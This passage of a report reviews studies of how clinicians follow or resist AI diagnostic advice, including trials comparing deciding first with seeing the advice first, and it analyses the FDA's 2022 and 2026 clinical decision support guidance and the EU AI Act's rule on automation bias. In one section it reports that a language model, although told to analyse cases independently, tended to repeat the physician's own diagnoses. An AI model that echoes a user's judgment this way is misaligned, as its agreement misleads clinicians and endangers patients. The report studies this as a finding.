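There is probably also a real difference in how following the advice affects the clinician's workload. In a written case, the physician has to produce a diagnosis, so accepting the model's saves work. A citation that seems to support the model's answer can make accepting it even more tempting. A red alert at Penda flags a problem with something the clinician has already done, and following it usually creates work, such as examining the patient again, ordering a test or changing a plan the clinician has just explained. In the first study, clinicians with AI Consult spent longer on each visit (a median of 16.4 minutes, compared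 with 13.0).

Encouragement may also matter. Unresolved red alerts fell after Penda introduced coaching, whereas the randomised trial added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool. Clinical officers in Nairobi also differ from physicians in Lahore in training and workload, and the studies did not separate these explanations.

Clinicians at work sometimes follow a model's advice. The Nigerian health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of their patients after reading the model's feedback. In contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found that the notes of doctors with the chatbot's help were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors without it. The researchers took this as strong evidence that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's content. The result eases concern about over-reliance,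 but the notes would look just as similar if doctors had ignored useful advice.

None of these trials randomly varied how the advice looked. Qazi's trial varied whether the advice was right, the simulated consultations varied whether the physician saw it, and the Penda studies varied whether the clinician had the tool. The pilot set a time limit for only one of its two series of cases, which contained different cases. The colours, the compulsory acknowledgement and the timing of AI Consult's alerts may each have helped, but its results cannot show which did. One follow-up to Qazi's trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, did randomise whether physicians saw a display of the model's accuracy with a traffic light for each case, and those who saw it scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

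Penda could run a similar test in its clinics. AI Consult already records every check, so it could show the same serious warning as a pop-up to some clinicians and as a bell to others. Reviewers would need to examine the patient as well as the notes.

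## Does it help if clinicians decide first and see the advice afterwards?

A clinician who sees the software's answer before forming her own may anchor on it, paying most attention to whatever fits it. If she decides first, she can compare her answer with the advice, and when they disagree she knows that at least one is wrong. But she can also anchor on her own answer, because she has put work into it and changing it means admitting a mistake. Deciding first could therefore make her more likely to keep her answer, whether it is right (a higher RSR) or wrong (a lower RAIR).

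### Ways to order judgment and advice

Radiologists call software a concurrent reader if it shows its advice while they read the scan, and a second reader if it shows its advice after they have read the scan unaided. Most commercial programs are validated for one of these uses, according to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging.

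Software can also give advice only when the clinician asks for it, or comment on a plan she has already written, as AI Consult does. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes that the clinician and the AI assess the case independently, and that a human approve the final choice without the AI influencing anyone's judgment. The clinician then doesn't have to tell good advice from bad, but a hospital would need a way to settle disagreements, such as asking a second clinician who hasn't seen the AI's answer.

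Few studies directly compare showing clinicians the advice from the start with showing it after they have decided. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a review of chest imaging, included 38 studies. In 19, physicians saw the AI's results with the image, and in 20 they saw them after reading the image unaided, so only one study can have used both.

### Radiologists reading X-rays of dogs

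*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. They all read the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each. The AI gave a percentage confidence for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then revealed the AI's and could revise their answers. The researchers balanced the groups for experience but do not describe the assignment as random.

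Radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start identified 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who decided first. The difference came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health (76% compared with 65%), while the rates for critical findings were 67% and 65%. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% with the AI shown from the start and 90% with it shown afterwards. The AI alone was 94% accurate.

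The radiologists who decided first rarely changed their minds, revising only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. Judging by the published figures, this seems to have made them less accurate. Their final answers differed from the AI's for about 11% of findings. Each finding was either present or absent, so either the AI or the radiologist was right each time. The AI was four percentage points more accurate than the radiologists' final answers, so it must have been right and they wrong for about 7.5% of findings, and the reverse for about 3.5%. The radiologists were therefore wrong in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. However, the "correct" answers were the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists, who often disagreed with each other about these images.

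### Physicians and a language model

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested the order of decision and advice with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each one, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

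The physicians used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to work as a collaborator. In one group, 27 physicians gave the model the case at the start and could use its analysis while forming their answers. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary references such as Google and PubMed, then gave the model the case and their answers, and then kept or revised those answers.

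Physicians scored 75% with ordinary references and 82% after they had also consulted the model. Those who consulted the model first scored 85%. The difference of 3.0 percentage points between the two orders (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6) could easily be due to chance. Consulting the model first had a clearer advantage of 8.9 points (1.1 to 16) for the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

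Physicians may have scored higher when the model went first simply because they followed it more closely. The model alone averaged 87%, well above the physicians' unaided score, so the advantage does not show that they reasoned better. Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors in the advice, so the trial cannot show which order would have protected physicians better from wrong advice.

When physicians answered first and then revised their answers after consulting the model, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again, since no group reconsidered its answers without the model.

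### A newer test with skin conditions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, randomly assigned 153 primary care physicians to give their first answer before or after seeing the AI's diagnosis. Each physician diagnosed skin conditions from 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 79% of the time. Physicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first later reconsidered each photograph with the AI's answer hidden, so both groups answered twice.

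*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians became noticeably more deferential when they saw the AI first, but the detailed results are less clear. The final accuracy of physicians who decided first was 2.0 points lower than that of physicians who saw the AI first (confidence interval: 9.1 points lower to 5.0 points higher). Among physicians who saw explanations from a language model, the share whom the researchers classed as deferential was 12 points lower when they decided first (confidence interval: 29 points lower to 4 points higher). The abstract of the version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, which Stanford lists, says only that showing the AI first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

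The measure of deference is also weak. Xu and colleagues classed a physician as deferential if she was wrong on every photograph that the AI got wrong. But physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, and each saw an average of two or three photographs that the AI got wrong. If these were as hard as the others, a physician who ignored the AI would still be classed as deferential about three-quarters of the time. The low starting accuracy also weakens the paper's conclusion that physicians resisted wrong advice, since they had few right answers to abandon.

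### How firmly clinicians keep their first answers

The veterinary radiologists were unusually reluctant to revise their answers. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who answered before seeing the AI's suggestions corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses afterwards. The physicians in Chanda's study, who also answered first, accepted 64% of the corrections that were right.

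One likely reason is that the language models in these two studies gave evidence for their answers, whereas the veterinary AI gave only a flag and a percentage. The radiologists also had 33 answers to reconsider for every image. But *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a breast ultrasound study, also found signs that readers cling to their first assessment. They changed it less when they saw the AI's results straight afterwards than when they read the images with the AI in a separate session.

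Clinicians may be less likely to change their answers on familiar kinds of cases. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians revised their plans after reading an AI's recommendations. They left 22.1% of their plans unchanged for ordinary clinic cases and 7.5% for specialist cases. In the specialist cases, the share of recommended care in their plans rose from 30.2% to 60.4%. The paper reports very few harmful changes, and one physician rejected advice to start a thyroid drug before a confirmatory test. With only nine physicians, the study is weak evidence about how clinicians in general handle bad advice.

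Clinicians who record an answer before seeing the advice may still abandon it when it is right. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues gave up about a third of their right answers when the model's advice was wrong.

### Waiting, asking and answering first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs meant to make people think before accepting advice. The participants were 199 online workers, not clinicians. For each photograph of a meal, they chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations and was wrong a quarter of the time.

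Some participants saw the suggestion at once, with or without a note about the AI's confidence. The three forcing designs made participants either wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or give their own answer first. The researchers found no significant differences among the three, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

When the AI was wrong, participants with a forcing design removed the ingredient it suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion at once. Participants with a forcing design chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion at once. Participants without any AI chose the right one 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing removed only part of the harm. On the stricter measure, which also counted the replacement, the drop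 in following wrong advice from 30% to 26% could be due to chance.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also reported slightly less trust in the AI and less desire to use it often, but neither difference was significant. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort, but the evidence is mixed. On the stricter measure, only these people improved significantly when the AI was wrong, but the others also got clearly better at choosing the ingredient to remove.

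Forcing may also fail on harder decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced when participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### Accuracy with right and wrong advice

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) can't be calculated for people who see the advice immediately, because both measures require an answer given before the advice. The next best option is to compare designs on accuracy when the advice is right and accuracy when it is wrong. A design that makes people more discerning should improve accuracy when the advice is wrong without reducing it when the advice is right.

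The table gives both figures for the two experiments where this is possible. The radiologists' results cover only the findings on which the researchers expected little disagreement. The online participants' results are for choosing the ingredient to remove. Their accuracy with right advice is calculated from the published averages and the fact that a quarter of the advice was wrong.

| | Accuracy when advice was right | Accuracy when advice was wrong |
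|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, AI shown at once | 96% | 62% |
| Radiologists, deciding first | 94% | 66% |
| Online participants, AI shown at once | about 72% | 8% |
| Online participants, forcing designs | about 67% | 27% |
| Online participants, no AI | about 40% | 49% |

In both experiments, people who saw the advice later did better when it was wrong and worse when it was right. Among the radiologists, both differences could be due to chance. Taken at face value, they mean that deciding first raises accuracy by four points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by two points when the advice is right. Deciding first would therefore improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings.

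The online experiment is more encouraging. Seeing the AI's suggestion at once raised accuracy by about 32 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 41 when the AI was wrong, compared with having no AI. Forcing removed nearly half of that harm but only about a sixth of the benefit, which suggests that it made participants more selective, not just less trusting. The lost benefit is a rough estimate, and on these figures forcing would improve overall accuracy, compared with showing the suggestion at once, only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

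The result probably depends on how obvious the errors were, as in the experiments on explanations. The simulated AI missed the main source of carbohydrates, which about half of the participants without AI could identify from the photograph.

### Comment on the clinician's own plan

Software that comments on a clinician's plan can address her reasoning, for example by pointing out a finding that her diagnosis doesn't explain, without supplying a complete alternative for her to copy. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a similar proposal based on Xu's results, in which the user gives a diagnosis first and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider.

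In Everett's trial, the model could produce a table that listed each diagnosis, showed whether the physician, the model or both had proposed it, and gave the evidence for and against it. Physicians who answered first saw the table straight after the model's analysis, and the others could ask for it. Because both groups could see the comments in the table, the trial does not show whether they work better than a plain answer.

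A problem with this design in the trial was that the model's analysis seemed to follow the physician's, even though the researchers had told it to analyse each case independently before commenting. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model had received them first, compared with 3% when it had not. The model may therefore repeat a physician's wrong diagnosis, so its agreement is weak evidence that she is right.

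Instructing the model to ignore the physician's answer was evidently not enough. It would be safer for the software to send the model only the case, save its analysis, and then send the physician's plan for comparison. The physician could still decide first without influencing the model's initial analysis.

### Time and resistance

Deciding first may take less extra time than expected, since clinicians usually form an opinion anyway. The veterinary radiologists spent about 190 seconds per image in either order. Everett's physicians took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when they consulted the model first, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. The European guide cites several chest imaging studies in which radiologists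 read faster but performed very slightly worse with the AI's results alongside the scan. Even an extra minute for each of 20 patients would be hard to fit into a busy clinic.

Clinicians may also feel that the advice slows them down even if it doesn't. The veterinary radiologists who decided first rated the AI's help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for those who saw it at once. They found it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36%, although that difference could be due to chance. A list of flags sends them back to an image they thought they had finished reading. Yet at least 95% of Everett's physicians in each group said they would use the model in their daily work. They had volunteered for a study of AI, and could discuss the case with the model instead of just checking its flags.

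In a clinic, the clinician should also make her first decision and see the advice before she explains her plan to the patient. Penda moved AI Consult's checks to earlier in the visit for this reason.

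## How do regulators treat directive advice?

The form of a program's advice can affect whether a regulator checks the program before clinicians use it. In the United States, much of the software that helps diagnose or treat disease is regulated as a medical device, so its maker may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. Congress exempted some clinical decision support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA has interpreted the exemption as favouring lists of options over single instructions. Companies therefore have a legal reason to prefer lists of options, whatever their effect on clinicians.

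### The four conditions

Software must meet four conditions in the Act to be exempt. The guidance now in force, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), includes their text. In plain words, the maker must intend the software to:

- work without acquiring or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors;
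- display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records, published studies or guidelines;
- support health professionals, or give them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease;
- let the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she is not meant to rely mainly on the software when deciding about a patient.

All four conditions concern what the software is for. A maker does not have to show that clinicians actually review the basis for its advice or notice its mistakes. The conditions don't mention single instructions, lists, risk scores or urgency. The FDA introduced those distinctions in its guidance, which explains how the agency interprets the law but is not legally binding.

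Some software, such as a program that analyses chest X-rays, is a device however it words its findings. But the FDA counts warnings about drug interactions, allergies and duplicate orders as recommendations, so most of the prescribing alerts that clinicians so often override can be exempt from device regulation.

### The 2022 guidance

The FDA published its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in September 2022 after two drafts. Under that version, a list of options met the condition on recommendations, whether or not the software ranked them. A single diagnosis, treatment or follow-up instruction did not, because the FDA considered that it directed the clinician instead of supporting her. The agency argued that, because of automation bias, clinicians are more likely to accept an answer without considering other information when the software gives only one than when it gives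 a list.

The FDA also treated a risk score or probability for a particular disease as a specific output, which failed the same condition. Even a message that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease failed, so descriptive wording did not protect a company from regulation. Yet the FDA's examples of acceptable recommendations included some plainly directive messages, such as advice to cancel a duplicate test. Whether the FDA considered advice a directive depended more on its content and the number of options than on whether it was worded as an instruction.

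The FDA held that software for time-critical decisions failed two conditions, because it does more than support clinicians and because they are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice.

Officials explained these rules in an October 2022 webinar, also titled FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). They said that a list could contain as few as a couple of options, and that advice to do nothing, on its own, sounded like a single directive. A participant from Duke University said developers could give clinicians more time by making an algorithm predict further ahead, and asked how many hours or days would be enough. An official replied that there was no single cut-off because it depended on the condition and setting.

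The officials also said that the agency did not intend to enforce its requirements on simple calculations in routine use, such as a risk score from a clinical guideline. That exception came from a separate policy. FDA's one-page summary for developers, *Your Clinical Decision Support Software*, listed risk scores as devices without mentioning the exception.

### What changed in 2026

The FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They consider it unusual that the agency made such large changes without asking for public comment. The FDA issued a corrected version on January 29 and still listed the January guidance as final in September.

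Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the FDA's condition on recommendations, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The software is still a device, so its maker depends on the FDA keeping this policy.

The FDA gives no general test for when only one option is appropriate. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Doctors can often choose among several suitable antibiotics, so the agency may intend to apply this limit loosely.

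The FDA also dropped its statement that a risk score is a specific output. In its examples, whether software is regulated now depends largely on how soon the predicted event might happen. The agency does not intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar information, but it will still regulate the same software as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA makes a similar distinction between predicting death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant and predicting death during the operation from nearly real-time measurements.

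Urgency now counts only against the condition on independent review. This makes little practical difference, because software has to meet all four conditions anyway.

In the revised guidance, the FDA also dropped its claim that a single answer makes automation bias more likely. That was reasonable, because physicians in the sepsis experiment described earlier did no better with several options than with one. The FDA kept its claim that urgency increases automation bias, citing a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference.

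Phrasing can still affect whether the FDA treats software as a device. In 2022 its examples of devices included software that used a patient's diagnosis and biopsy results to identify a specific cancer drug. In 2026 it removed that example and added a similar one to its list of exempt software, which uses the same information to show the doctor that the patient belongs to a group for which a cancer drug is approved. A doctor might well draw the same conclusion from either message.

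### Three ways to phrase advice about sepsis

Suppose a hospital's software finds signs of sepsis in a patient's record. It could tell the doctor to start treatment, list some options, or report a risk score. The table shows how regulators would probably classify each message under the two versions of the guidance. The last three rows show the same three types of message for a less urgent decision, the follow-up of a patient who has recovered from sepsis. The table assumes that the software uses ordinary information from the record and explains the basis for its output well enough. If it analysed continuous readings from a monitor, it would be a device whatever the wording.

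| Advice | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| "Start antibiotics for sepsis now" | Device (single directive, urgent) | Device (single directive, urgent) |
| "Possible sepsis: consider antibiotics, fluids or blood cultures" | Device (urgent) | Device (urgent) |
| "Risk of sepsis in the next 12 hours: 40%" | Device (risk score, urgent) | Device (urgent) |
| "Book a clinic visit in two weeks" | Device (single directive) | Device, but no enforcement if this is the only appropriate option |
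| "Consider a clinic visit, a blood test or physiotherapy" | Exempt | Exempt |
| "Risk of sepsis again within a year: 20%" | Device (risk score) | Probably no enforcement |

A company cannot keep its software from being classed as a device by rewording the advice if that advice is urgent. Both versions of the guidance list software as a device if it detects sepsis from a patient's record and raises an alarm.

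In 2022, the follow-up advice was exempt from regulation only if it was worded as a list of options. A company that believed every patient should have a clinic visit could have avoided regulation by adding two less useful options. The 2026 version reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because a list is exempt by law, while a single recommendation goes unregulated only if the agency chooses not to enforce the rules.

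The boundary between time-critical and other advice is also unclear. Both versions treat software as time-critical if it uses daily measurements to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need hospital care, although the doctor might have days to act. A prediction of sepsis within a month could therefore count as time-critical or not.

Language models don't fit neatly into these categories, because the same system can give a list of options in one answer and a single instruction in the next, depending on the doctor's question. A company could tell the model to always offer options, but it would have to check that the model did so.

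### The European Union's rule on automation bias

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. The provision, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to stay aware of this bias, "as appropriate and proportionate". This duty applies particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. The provision does not distinguish between advice presented as an order, a list or a risk score.

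Most AI for clinical decision support counts as high-risk because European law requires an outside body to assess it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Some lower-risk devices that makers can certify themselves may fall outside the high-risk category.

The requirement applies to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2028, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. The EU changed the dates in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

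The requirement may never apply directly to medical devices. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, describes a separate European Commission proposal that would remove devices from the direct scope of the high-risk rules. The July regulation also lets the Commission limit particular requirements where product-specific laws already give equal protection.

Even if the rule applies, making clinicians aware of automation bias may not achieve much, since the medical students in the prescribing experiment followed false alarms despite a warning. A company might try to comply by adding a paragraph to its training materials without changing what clinicians see on the screen. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on AI providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

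### Can clinicians judge the basis for advice?

The FDA recommends that makers meet the American condition on independent review by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the information the software uses, and explaining in plain language how they developed and tested it. The software should also show what is known about the particular patient and what is missing. These recommendations can be demanding. In one example, software ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, but does not provide the full studies or show which ones best match the patient. The FDA considers the software a device for that reason, even though it gives a list of treatments and the decision is not urgent.

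The American and European rules are both based on the assumption that clinicians with the right information can judge advice for themselves. The evidence gives this only limited support. Heat maps did little to help clinicians resist a biased model, and physicians usually gave up a correct answer when they thought a citation supported the language model's wrong one. But these experiments did not test the fuller descriptions that the FDA recommends, which might work better if clinicians read them.

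The 2026 guidance advises makers to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the clinician. This is sensible, but a short summary may leave out the detail a clinician would need to notice a mistake.

### For and against the American rule

One argument for regulating urgent advice is that a doctor treating a patient with sepsis may not have time to check it, so someone else should. Regulation lets the FDA examine evidence of the software's safety and effectiveness before many hospitals use it, without banning it. NCHR, an American research centre that takes no money from companies whose products it studies, warned in comments on an earlier draft that decision support could harm patients as well as help them. It wanted the FDA to be clearer about what information the agency needed to classify software.

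The exemption also gives companies a reason to disclose what their software uses and how well it performed in tests, because they must do so to avoid regulation. Hospitals can use that information when choosing software, even if few doctors read it during a consultation.

Critics of the 2022 guidance argued that the FDA had exceeded the law. In *Legal expert*, Al-Faruque (2022) reported one expert's view that the guidance contradicted the Act and would be a disaster for industry. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics also said that the extra conditions discouraged companies from developing useful software. In its *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024), the Senate HELP Committee asked how the agency had considered small providers, since many medical practices develop their own tools. A small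 clinic might abandon a helpful tool if it had to follow the same rules as a device manufacturer.

The legal objection is more convincing against the limit on single recommendations than against the limit on urgent advice. A single recommendation still counts as a recommendation, and a doctor can review its basis at least as easily as the basis for five. But she needs time to review anything independently, so the limit on urgent advice is a natural reading of the Act.

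The argument about innovation depends on how good the unregulated software would be. If it is accurate, delaying it harms patients it would have helped. If it is often wrong, the experiments with planted errors suggest that clinicians will miss many of its mistakes, even when it shows its reasons. That is a reason for caution about the 2026 changes, which leave more software without an outside check. However, the earlier preference for lists was not a good way to identify dangerous software.

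The FDA already notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software allows independent review. These tests could include some wrong recommendations and measure how often clinicians reject them while still accepting the right ones. The results would give the agency direct evidence about whether clinicians can review recommendations independently, as the exemption assumes.
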